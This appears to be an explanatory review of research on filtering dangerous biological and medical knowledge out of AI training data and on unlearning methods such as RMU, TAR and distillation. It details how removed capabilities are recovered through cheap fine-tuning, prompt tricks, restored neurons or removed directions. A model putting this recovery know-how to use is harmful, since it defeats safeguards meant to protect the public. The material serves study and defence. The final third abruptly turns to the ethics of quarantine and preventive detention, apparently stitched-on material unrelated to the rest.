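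But the estimate covers only computing and assumes that suitable text is already available. Maiwald and colleagues say that it may not always be, and that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. EleutherAI thinks good data could become the main obstacle. The creators of the datasets and tests it used reported spending over 200,000 dollars on them, and EleutherAI suggests that collecting fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

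Most of the sequences needed to restore a filtered capability to a protein model are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest model's performance on viral proteins with 12 to 20 hours of computing on a single processor, for 47 to 79 dollars. At the same rates, restoring the 650-million-weight model cost about 15 dollars. Recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which would matter little to someone interested in viruses. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can be selective but isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

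Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the capability harder to recover. They removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20 percent of all tokens, and used the most strongly medical of these as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

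| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, DETER required over 20 times as much medical text as document filtering alone. This exceeds the working definition of removal, because the model is now harder to train on the subject than one that never saw it. DETER also reduced performance in biology slightly more. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small in absolute terms.

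The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns from filtered text during pretraining. It doesn't mean that teaching the model medicine later takes 7,000 times as much effort, because a model that already knows English and biology has a large head start. In the table, Glarou and Jaggi's version of token filtering only about doubled the effort needed to recover the capability, compared with document filtering.

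Document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens here, while EleutherAI's models resisted some 300 million, but the two experiments used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model could predict medical papers well, and some of that improvement may come from learning how such papers are written, whereas EleutherAI asked factual questions. EleutherAI's unfiltered model was also much larger and had probably learned more, which left more to recover. The amount of training needed to recover a capability can therefore be compared across studies only when they define success the same way.

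### Supplying the missing information

A user may be able to put the missing information in the prompt instead of changing the weights. EleutherAI prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard, but trivial with a summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did badly on their own but well when the prompt included the summaries. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models but had not affected their ability to read, and a model with a search tool could find the text itself. Filtering probably offers the least protection when the dangerous information is easy to find online.

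EleutherAI also trained the filtered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes a chosen subject. The models then did badly even with the summary in the prompt. But no combination of defences that EleutherAI tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford think filtering still has an advantage for a model that runs on a company's own computers. A model without the knowledge has to look things up or reason at length, which gives the company's classifiers more text to check. This advantage does not apply to open-weight models.

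Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, their filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make such a model refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about the other.

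Filtering is less useful against bad behaviour that requires no specialist knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and in some tests the resulting models were easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI speculates that filtering works differently for toxicity than for virology because a model can be abusive without knowing precise facts, while scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data.

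### Filtering in released models

Some developers of biological models have relied on filtering as their main safeguard. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. The team behind ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. They reported that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

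Evo 2 has had more outside testing. Scale AI, which studied it with Princeton University and other partners, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in its hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Another group fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes excluded from its training data and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so we can't say how much ability the filter prevented or how much of it this fine-tuning restored. They trained their own pairs of models partly to fill this gap.

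Filtering is common among general-purpose models but less well documented. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use at least basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Maiwald and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. "Filtering" can mean anything from using a short list of banned terms to using a trained classifier, so a reader learns little from the term about what a model doesn't know. To assess a developer's claim, an outsider would need to know what share of the data was removed, how this affected the model's knowledge of dangerous and neighbouring subjects, and what happened when someone tried to teach the material back. Chen and colleagues published a good deal about the effects on both kinds of subject in Anthropic's experiment, but left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

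### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Among the models whose size these studies report, EleutherAI's are the largest, with 6.9 billion weights. Anthropic describes its own only as medium-sized. The most capable models today are much better at reasoning than these, and it is an open question whether filtering would work as well on them.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in those of Maiwald and colleagues, which seems encouraging. It may also widen with more training, because the effect of filtering was still growing when Maiwald and colleagues stopped, well short of the usual training length for their kind of model. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes differences between sizes less certain.

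Filtered models can also become more capable as they grow, even if the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. In the mutation test, increasing model size improved the filtered protein models about a third as much as the unfiltered ones. A very large filtered model could therefore lag far behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still outperform a smaller unfiltered model that people already consider dangerous. For a developer deciding whether to publish a filtered model, what it can do matters more than how far it lags behind a model that nobody will release.

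The studies also disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. However, Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering are closer to Rathi and Radford's. The number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly as the models grew, although larger models use more compute per token. It would be unwise to rely on size alone to make recovery require a lot of compute.

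A more basic worry is that a capable model could deduce what the filter removed. Scientists made the original discoveries without reading about them, and a model that reasons well enough from general biology might repeat some of them. Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility that filtering becomes less effective again once models pass a certain size, because very capable models could learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that slip through the filter or appear in a prompt.

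The protein experiments offer some evidence on both sides. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 percent of the original gap, using only material that the filter would have allowed. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed clearly ahead. When they filtered out only some virus families, performance fell mainly on those families. This suggests that the models had not just inferred the missing families from the others, and had not needed them to model the rest. But protein models don't reason in words or plan experiments, so these results don't show how far a leading general-purpose model could get by reasoning through the problem.

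If a model can reconstruct what a narrow filter removes, the developer can filter more broadly, but a broader filter also removes more of the biology and chemistry that make the model useful to scientists. EleutherAI's results suggest there is some room to do this. Its filter removed less than a tenth of the documents and lowered scores on the target subject to chance in one test format, without measurable harm to unrelated subjects. But those scores came from short factual questions, and a model that fails them might still help with a long project if it can search the literature and reason about what it finds.

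The filter is also harder to build for larger models. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data. Rathi and Radford note that it is therefore important to learn how much computing power a labelling model needs relative to the model being trained, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights.

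## Taking a capability out of a trained model

Filtering only works if the developer does it before pretraining, but the need to remove a capability often becomes clear later. Testers may discover the capability only once the model exists, when pretraining again would be very expensive. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model did not choose the training data. A customer who fine-tunes a model through its developer's paid service may add back knowledge that filtering kept out. Unlearning could help in all these cases because it starts from the trained weights.

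Researchers first worked on unlearning for privacy, so that a company asked to delete someone's records could make its model forget them without retraining. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that privacy and data removal have been the field's main focus. They describe unlearning as the ability to selectively forget or suppress knowledge, but suppressed knowledge is still in the model. Forgetting a subject is also harder than forgetting a person, because a company knows which records to delete but nobody has a complete list of the passages that taught a model virology.

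### The objective

Most methods fine-tune the model to make the following sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at text from the forget domain. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at other text or, in some methods, if it merely handles that text differently. α sets how much the developer will let the model worsen on other text to get more forgetting.

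Gradient difference, which *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes as very common, uses the model's ordinary prediction error for both terms but reverses the sign of the forget term. Suppose, for illustration, that one change to the weights raises the error by 2.0 on forget text and 0.5 on retain text, and another raises it by 1.2 and 0.1. If α, the weight on the retain term, is 1, the first change alters the sum by −2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the second by −1.2 + 0.1 = −1.1. The first is better because it lowers the sum more. With α = 5, the results are +0.5 and −0.7, so the second is better. Prediction error has no upper limit, so this method can go on damaging a model long after it has stopped answering questions about the subject.

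Choosing the retain text is difficult for every method. A developer can collect examples of what the model should forget, but the model should keep everything else it knows, which is too much to collect. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* distinguishes under-forgetting, where the unwanted information comes back when someone rephrases the question, from over-forgetting, where the model also loses related knowledge it was meant to keep.

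A single neuron can show how closely the two kinds of knowledge are connected. A neuron is a small unit of the network that adds a fixed signal to the model's computation when it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found one in a Llama model that pushes the answer towards "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model forget the program might also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. The model probably wouldn't even forget the program, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

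Both terms in the sum measure the model's output or, in some methods, its internal signals, but not what the weights still contain. Erasing a fact and blocking it from the output can therefore give the same result, and training will produce whichever it reaches first.

### RMU and the WMDP test

The best-known method for dangerous knowledge is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to disturb the model's internal signals on hazardous text while leaving them alone on harmless text. Let h(x) be the signals that leave a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and let h₀(x) be the same signals in an untouched copy of the model. Before training starts, the developer picks a random direction u and a large number c. The two losses are then

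L_forget = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² for x in the forget text

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² for x in the retain text

The double bars measure the distance between two sets of signals. The forget loss is smallest when every hazardous passage produces the same large, meaningless signal. The later layers then receive no usable information, and the model becomes incoherent. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes this as flooding the model with "junk". The retain loss is smallest when harmless text produces exactly the same signals as before.

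Li and colleagues published their method with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options. The experts who wrote them avoided truly sensitive information and asked about related knowledge, such as the precursors or components of something dangerous. TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* quotes a question about which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus is useful for studying herpesviruses.

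The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that the benchmark's first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT. TIME called the technique a "mind wipe". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, hoped that unlearning would become standard in future models. Li and colleagues later replaced CUT with RMU, which they reported greatly reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving general ability. They also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts could recover the knowledge.

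A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. GPT-4 got 82 percent on the biology questions, yet TIME cited research suggesting that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. Li and colleagues thought a low score was informative, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. This inference is reasonable for an untreated model but much less reliable for one trained to score low, and most of the later evidence concerns this difference.

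### Testing whether the information has left the weights

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed the kind of relearning test that Kaleem later ran on his small models. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether it also improves on others that cannot be inferred from them.

The design depends on the two groups being independent. For one dataset, Deeb and Roger used questions from different school and university subjects. For another, they used WMDP without the questions that repeated a fact or tested a skill. Their results therefore apply to facts and don't show whether skills are easier or harder to remove.

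Fine-tuning restored 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The share is somewhat lower after correcting for guessing, but that is still a very poor result for a method that is supposed to remove knowledge. For example, a model that originally got 60 percent of four-option questions right would return to about 53 percent, which is 28 of its original 35 points above chance, or about 80 percent.

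The results differed on a fourth dataset. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, fine-tuned models on them, then applied unlearning. At first they could recover these facts too, but after a reviewer's comment they discovered that some names had more than one birthday. Once they fixed the error, they could no longer recover anything. Unlearning may therefore work better on facts a model learned recently in fine-tuning than on those it learned in pretraining. Kaleem's experiments also used fine-tuning to teach invented facts, so methods that did fairly well in them may do worse on virology.

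The test would be fair even if unlearning removed the facts but left a distinctive trace that let the model fill them in after a little training on related facts. If the facts are independent, the model can fill in the right answers only if that trace somehow records them, and an attacker could use that record just as well as the original.

### How the knowledge stays hidden

Deeb and Roger showed that knowledge remained in the weights, but not how the models kept it out of their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked inside public models that other researchers had modified to forget computer security. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concludes that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

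Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 computer-security questions in WMDP, according to the news site Infobae. In the usual version of the test, a model picks one of four letters. The models' scores on this version fell towards chance, suggesting that they had lost the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

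Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on computer-security text but stayed weak on other text. These neurons add noise that disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger, which in this case is the subject of computer security.

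Four methods use the second mechanism, which acts later: gradient ascent, which increases the error on forget text; NPO and SimNPO, which are gentler variants of it; and TAR. The models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. According to 凤凰网, these methods amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times and in TAR's case by hundreds of times. This may be why they also damaged performance on other text, as Infobae reports.

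Shone and Dunlap could also undo some of the suppression directly. In a few of the models they tested, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their original state brought some of the correct answers back to first place, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For CUT and another method, K-FADE, they removed a single direction from the models' internal signals. 凤凰网 reports that the share of questions on which the correct answer came first then rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

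These results suggest that 14 may be an undercount. A model that ranks the right answer first on only 32 to 47 percent of questions would not meet the "most questions" standard, even though much of its knowledge was evidently still there. The count could also be too high, because a model that had never read about computer security would still get some of these questions right through general knowledge or lucky guesses. Only a comparison with such a model would show how many. However, general knowledge and guessing can't explain why restoring a few dozen specific neurons brings answers back when restoring random ones doesn't.

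Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. They studied public research models, and a company's own unlearning might work better. But other researchers have seen something similar. *Erase or Hide?*, which is about private information, reports that widely used methods create "spurious unlearning neurons" that counteract the knowledge instead of erasing it.

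The standard test may even favour methods that hide knowledge over methods that erase it. A developer trains the model to forget a particular collection of text, but the test covers the whole subject, including facts that were not in the collection. A method that erased only the facts in the text would leave the others intact, so it would appear less effective than one that adds noise whenever the subject comes up, which would lower the score on all of them. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a method that truly erased information might do badly on current tests. They doubt that a trained model can completely forget facts that nobody listed for removal, and suggest separating dangerous knowledge during training instead.

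### Recovering knowledge by prompting

An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without access to the model's weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which unlearned models passed standard tests but still revealed supposedly forgotten facts in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered such facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests. That is the highest rate they found, so it doesn't show how often unlearning usually fails.

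Some methods resist prompting much better than others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared eight methods on three model families, using WMDP. RMU and TAR resisted prompting well, while ELM was vulnerable to tricks as simple as adding irrelevant text in Hindi. The paper treats the good results as signs of robust removal, but Shone and Dunlap's results suggest another explanation, at least for TAR, which seems to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it. Prompts can fail to get past such a block even when the knowledge is intact.

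### Making the loss last

Tamper-resistant unlearning is meant to keep fine-tuning from restoring a capability that has been removed. TAR, the main example, simulates this attack during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden subject, measures how much the copy recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. Its weakness is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate. TAR has proved vulnerable to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A developer could include LoRA in the simulated attacks, but an attacker could still use a method that wasn't included.

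In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) attribute the failures of unlearning partly to poorly targeted updates. When a model processes a dangerous fact, most of its internal signals represent general things such as grammar or common concepts. An ordinary unlearning update disrupts these signals along with the fact, and later training easily repairs them. CIR identifies the common signals and removes them from the calculation of the weight update, so that the update affects only what is specific to the fact.

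Sondej and Yang removed knowledge from an eight-billion-weight Llama model, attacked the model to bring the knowledge back, and then measured its accuracy. After the attack, their method had reduced accuracy on dangerous biology 80 times as much as the best alternative they tested, and on computer security 30 times as much. These ratios depend on how little the alternative achieved. If it reduced accuracy by a quarter of a point, 80 times as much would be 20 points. Prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 0.1 percent. The method takes less than three seconds per fact on one processor, or under an hour for a thousand facts. But someone must specify which facts to target, and a dangerous ability may depend on many that nobody has thought to list.

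Another approach, called distillation, is to train a new model on the outputs of the unlearned one. The unlearned model acts as a teacher, and a student with random weights learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can't learn any information about viruses that those weights contain but the teacher's outputs don't reflect.

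In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models. They tried to make some models forget Korean but keep English, and others forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They then retrained the models on the forgotten material. The distilled students relearned it more slowly than the unlearned teachers in every comparison, and some were almost as slow as models that had never learned it. By the working definition, these students come close to real removal.

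The method fails if the teacher's outputs still reveal too much of the capability. When Lee and colleagues used RMU on arithmetic, it suppressed the skill poorly, and the student relearned it quickly. Shone and Dunlap's study suggests that this could be a common problem. A model may choose the wrong letter in a test while still giving the correct answer the highest probability, and the student copies the probabilities. A developer would therefore have to check the teacher's probabilities, not just its test score, before distilling.

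Distillation also gives up much of the saving in computing that made unlearning attractive. The student has to learn everything else from scratch, which may take nearly as much text as pretraining did, and the teacher has to make predictions for all of that text. Making predictions takes roughly a third of the computing needed for training, so with two models of the same size, distillation uses about a third more computing per word than ordinary pretraining. The total is lower only if the student can learn from less text. Lee and colleagues offer a compromise in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with random noise added to its weights. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the rest of the model.

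A commenter on their work argued that distilling an RMU model is a form of data filtering. If RMU amounts to producing noise whenever the text looks harmful, the student learns something useful only from the harmless text, much as if a classifier had sorted the documents. This argument seems broadly right. The commenter also asked whether a separate classifier would work as well. A developer who can afford to train a new model should at least compare distillation with ordinary filtering, where it is easier to inspect what the filter removed.

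A cheaper option is to plan for removal during pretraining by collecting the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Selective gradient masking*, a summary of research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports that fine-tuning reversed RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, in 50 steps (about 13 million tokens), but needed 350 steps to reverse a method of this kind. This is a clear improvement, but 350 steps is still not many, and developers can't apply the method to a model they have already trained.

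### Whether controlling outputs is enough

Most unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. A developer might accept this and judge unlearning only by how well it controls what a model produces. This view is compatible with *Position* (2026), which argues that controlling a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from aligning its values. The paper classifies unlearning, like refusal training, as control through learning.

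There is a good case for the more modest aim of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's outputs rather than erasing it. A model can help an attacker only through what it produces, so knowledge that never affects its output does no harm. Testers can also measure outputs, but they can't prove that knowledge is absent. And because dangerous and harmless facts share so much of the network, a targeted block may do less damage to useful knowledge than a serious attempt at erasure. Like filtering, erasure also would not stop a model from stating a fact it can deduce.

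This argument is fairly convincing for a closed model, because users can't alter its neurons and the developer can watch for attempts to get around the block. EleutherAI, which is very critical of suppression in general, says it is plausibly effective only when users interact with a model through interfaces the developer monitors. Li and colleagues also had closed models in mind when they proposed unlearning. They suggested that a company could apply it after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service, to remove anything dangerous the customer had added.

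Unlearning can also stop some attacks that refusal training can't. If someone persuades an ordinary model to stop refusing, it gives a useful answer, but a model treated with RMU should still produce nonsense. The protection is weaker when the attacker disguises the subject, because RMU, like a classifier, depends on detecting hazardous text, and the same disguise might get past both. The Microsoft result matters most here, because every user of a closed model can prompt it. A developer who wants only to control outputs therefore still has to show that the method works against people who are trying hard to defeat it, and results on the letter-choice version of WMDP can't show this.

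The first step of the argument fails for an open-weight model, because the developer controls the outputs of the version it publishes but anyone can make another version. Some of the repairs described above are less of a threat than they seem, because they need the original model. Shone and Dunlap had to know what the neurons were like before unlearning, and *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* finds the direction of the junk signal by comparing the treated model with the original. A developer can make both repairs harder by never publishing the untreated weights. But the attack that Deeb and Roger used needs only the treated model and some of the missing facts, which an attacker could find in a textbook.

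A developer can still claim that unlearning makes an open-weight model take more effort to misuse, provided it measures how much more. RMU adds very little, because 50 steps of fine-tuning can undo it. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in a finished model and wants to publish the weights, distilling a new model or pretraining again on filtered data is more credible, but both cost far more than unlearning. A developer who can't afford either can keep the model closed, and blocking its outputs then has some chance of working.

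## Quarantine and preventive detention: two grounds for acting before harm is done

Quarantine and preventive detention confine people because of what might happen if they stayed free, whereas punishment responds to something a person has done. A traveller who may have caught a dangerous infection has to spend two weeks in a room, although she has done nothing wrong. A violent offender stays locked up after serving his sentence because a court expects him to attack someone again. Most people accept quarantine, while preventive detention has drawn severe criticism. The usual explanation is that the two dangers have different sources, but philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

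### Two practices that look alike

Thomas Douglas, the philosopher who proposed the narrower definition of the dual-use problem, compares the two practices in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019). He defines preventive detention as holding an offender for longer than punishment can justify, in order to prevent further crimes. Suppose punishment can justify at most five years of a ten-year sentence. If the authorities hold the offender for the other five because they think he is still dangerous, those years are preventive detention. Douglas uses "quarantine" to mean confining either people who may have been exposed to a disease or people known to be infected, though health officials call the second practice isolation.

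Quarantine and preventive detention both severely restrict a person's movements to protect others. Unlike detention under mental health law, both usually apply to people who can run their own lives. A person in quarantine doesn't deserve to be confined, and neither does an offender in preventive detention, who has already served whatever time he deserved. Yet many scholars who object to preventive detention say nothing against quarantine.

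Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, defines preventive detention more broadly, as holding any sane person to prevent crimes he doesn't yet intend, whether or not he has ever broken the law. The definition excludes someone who has already begun an attack. Corrado thinks the state's power to stop such a person is easier to justify than its power to punish.

Detention needs to be justified even when it isn't called punishment. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges deny bail to defendants they considered dangerous, reasoning that this was regulation and not punishment. Corrado objects that the label doesn't settle whether it is wrong to lock up innocent people. But he also rejects the rule that the state may confine people only for crimes they have committed, because that rule would forbid quarantine too.

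### Where the danger comes from

Someone with a highly contagious airborne disease endangers the people around her whatever she decides to do. This is risk from a possessed property, meaning risk that exists because of what a person or thing carries. A man whom the police expect to commit a robbery endangers others only if he decides to rob someone. This is risk from voluntary conduct, which becomes harm only if a responsible person chooses to act harmfully. He is entitled to make that choice, and he may decide not to rob anyone. The usual explanation is that detention wrongs him by treating the choice as already made, and that quarantine doesn't wrong the sick woman in this way because the danger she poses doesn't depend on a choice.

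Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, accepts that the state may quarantine innocent, responsible people who have a communicable disease if nothing less intrusive will prevent them from infecting others. The justification, he writes, "requires no action or potential action" by the person confined. In his view, quarantine targets microorganisms, and the loss of freedom is an unwanted side effect. Morse knows that people also spread disease through their conduct, and he treats some of those cases as dangerous conduct. A patient whose disease spreads only through what she chooses to do may therefore belong in the same category as a robber.

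Morse's later work casts doubt on whether the distinction settles the matter. In *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, Morse (2004) concludes that purely preventive detention is more common than people think and violates basic American assumptions about liberty, but he also sets out a case for it. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, he argues that liberty is best protected by confining people only for desert or disease, and accepts that this will make the public somewhat less safe.

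### Prediction and free choice

Corrado doubts that the difficulty of predicting who will commit a crime is enough to rule out preventive detention. He cites estimates that, with the methods available when he wrote, the state would detain at least one harmless person for every person who would have offended. But we keep cars without brakes off the road without asking which of them would have caused an accident. If six out of ten people will commit murder and nobody knows which six, detaining all ten needlessly takes away four people's freedom, while releasing them all leads to six deaths. Corrado argues that anyone who thinks detention wrong needs an objection that would still apply if predictions improved, though he isn't recommending detention here.

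Corrado also argues that a choice can be entirely predictable and still be free. Suppose someone has sworn not to answer the phone for an hour, then hears that their child has been in an accident and that the hospital is about to call. We can be certain that they will answer, but they still answer freely. On this view, perfect prediction would not remove the moral problem either, because a man who was certain to commit a crime could still have a real choice, and his dangerousness would not be like a disease.

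Corrado reports that the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1979 that detaining dangerous people who had committed no crime was no more objectionable in theory than quarantine. Infected people can often choose to keep away from others, just as dangerous people can choose to behave well. If having that choice rules out detention, it should also rule out quarantine. *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (Schoeman 1981) sets out conditions under which civil detention, which takes place outside the criminal law, might be legitimate. Douglas cites Schoeman among those who would compensate people for the burdens of quarantine.

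Jean Floud and Warren Young replied that everyone has a right to be presumed harmless until they commit a crime. Corrado finds this unhelpful. The presumption of innocence concerns guilt, so it makes sense that only evidence of guilt can defeat it. A presumption of harmlessness concerns danger, but Floud and Young don't explain why evidence of danger can't defeat it. Their right seems to restate the conclusion they want to defend.

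### Whether a dangerous person must confine himself

Michael Davis and Morse had each proposed a way to turn preventive detention into ordinary punishment. The state would tell a dangerous man, whom Corrado calls Jones, that he is very likely to hurt someone, and offer him a place in a special facility. If he refused, the state would punish him for recklessly endangering others. Morse's version applied only to people with a record of serious violence who knew they were extremely likely to cause harm in the immediate future. On this argument, Jones has no right to remain free because he must either accept confinement or commit a crime by refusing it.

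Corrado replies that Jones does no wrong by staying free unless he has a duty to confine himself, and that such a duty is hard to find. It doesn't follow from his duty not to hurt anyone later. For example, if you owe two equal debts tomorrow but can pay only one, a duty to do whatever is necessary to avoid defaulting on each would forbid you to pay either, because paying one would make you default on the other.

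Even if Jones did have a duty to do whatever was necessary to prevent the harm, he wouldn't have to lock himself up, because he could decide not to attack anyone. But a woman with a highly contagious disease might infect others despite taking every precaution she knows of, so staying away from people may be the only way to protect them. Corrado compares her to a drunk driver, who has little control over whether the car hurts anyone once it is moving.

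On this account, the case for quarantine may depend on how the disease spreads. Corrado suggests that patients may be unable to control the spread of tuberculosis, while HIV may spread only through identifiable voluntary acts. If so, confining people because they have HIV is open to the same objection as preventive detention. Corrado admits that the account also has an odd result. The state may confine a person who would infect others by accident, but not a person who would do it deliberately and hasn't yet tried.

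Jones's ability to refrain shows that he has done nothing wrong so far. That is little comfort to his likely victims, since the only reason to detain him is that he probably won't refrain. Corrado accepts this and allows that the state may sometimes detain such a person for the common good, but says it would then be taking something that belongs to him and would have to compensate him for it.

### Douglas's hard and soft claims

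Douglas distinguishes two claims that critics of preventive detention might make. The soft claim is that preventive detention is typically worse than quarantine in at least one respect, and the hard claim is that it always is. He leaves the soft claim to empirical research and argues against the hard one. He considers only forms of both practices that exist or are likely to exist. He also assumes that offenders have not lost any relevant rights through their past crimes, which makes preventive detention harder to defend.

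He quickly rejects four arguments for the hard claim because each has exceptions. Preventive detention may usually protect the public less than quarantine does, but detaining an unrepentant terrorist probably does more good than quarantining someone from an affected region who has had no close contact with anyone infected. Labelling someone dangerous may make him more likely to offend, but quarantine can also spread infection when officials house healthy people with infected ones. Criminal risk assessments can carry a heavy stigma, but so can a diagnosis of HIV. These assessments often burden disadvantaged people most, but tuberculosis is also more common among immigrants, homeless people and prisoners.

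The critics have a more promising argument based on desert. Many people believe that criminal courts must never impose more suffering than an offender deserves, and preventive detention breaks this rule by definition. But someone in quarantine usually deserves no confinement at all, so critics have to explain why the rule applies to courts and not to health authorities.

One explanation is that courts, unlike health authorities, exist partly to give people what they deserve. Douglas answers that the rule mainly serves to stop the state from punishing innocent people, or punishing minor offenders harshly, for public benefit, and that this reason applies whatever the institution's purpose. Another explanation is that health authorities are badly equipped to judge what people deserve. But they would rarely need to judge individual cases, since they can safely assume that almost nobody in quarantine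 deserves it.

A critic could also argue that courts are responsible for giving people what they deserve, so other institutions don't have to be. This would make sense if courts corrected the undeserved suffering that other institutions cause, but they do nothing for people who suffer in quarantine. Douglas's replies are convincing as far as they go. If undeserved confinement is morally bad, that counts against both quarantine and preventive detention, and quarantine shows that preventing harm can sometimes outweigh it.

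### The argument from respect

The argument from respect depends on the source of the danger. An offender is dangerous because of how he may use his capacity to reason and choose, so it seems the state should try to reduce the danger by reasoning with him, for example in therapy. If it simply locks him up, it treats him like one of the "beasts in a circus", a phrase Douglas quotes from Andrew von Hirsch. Quarantine doesn't involve reasoning with people either, but this doesn't insult them if their reasoning isn't what makes them dangerous.

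Douglas mentions a doubt about this. Perhaps what matters is whether appealing to someone's reason would reduce the danger, not whether the danger comes from their choices. If an infected woman would stay at home when asked, it might be disrespectful to lock her in without asking. For the sake of argument, however, Douglas assumes that quarantine is respectful and asks whether preventive detention must always be disrespectful.

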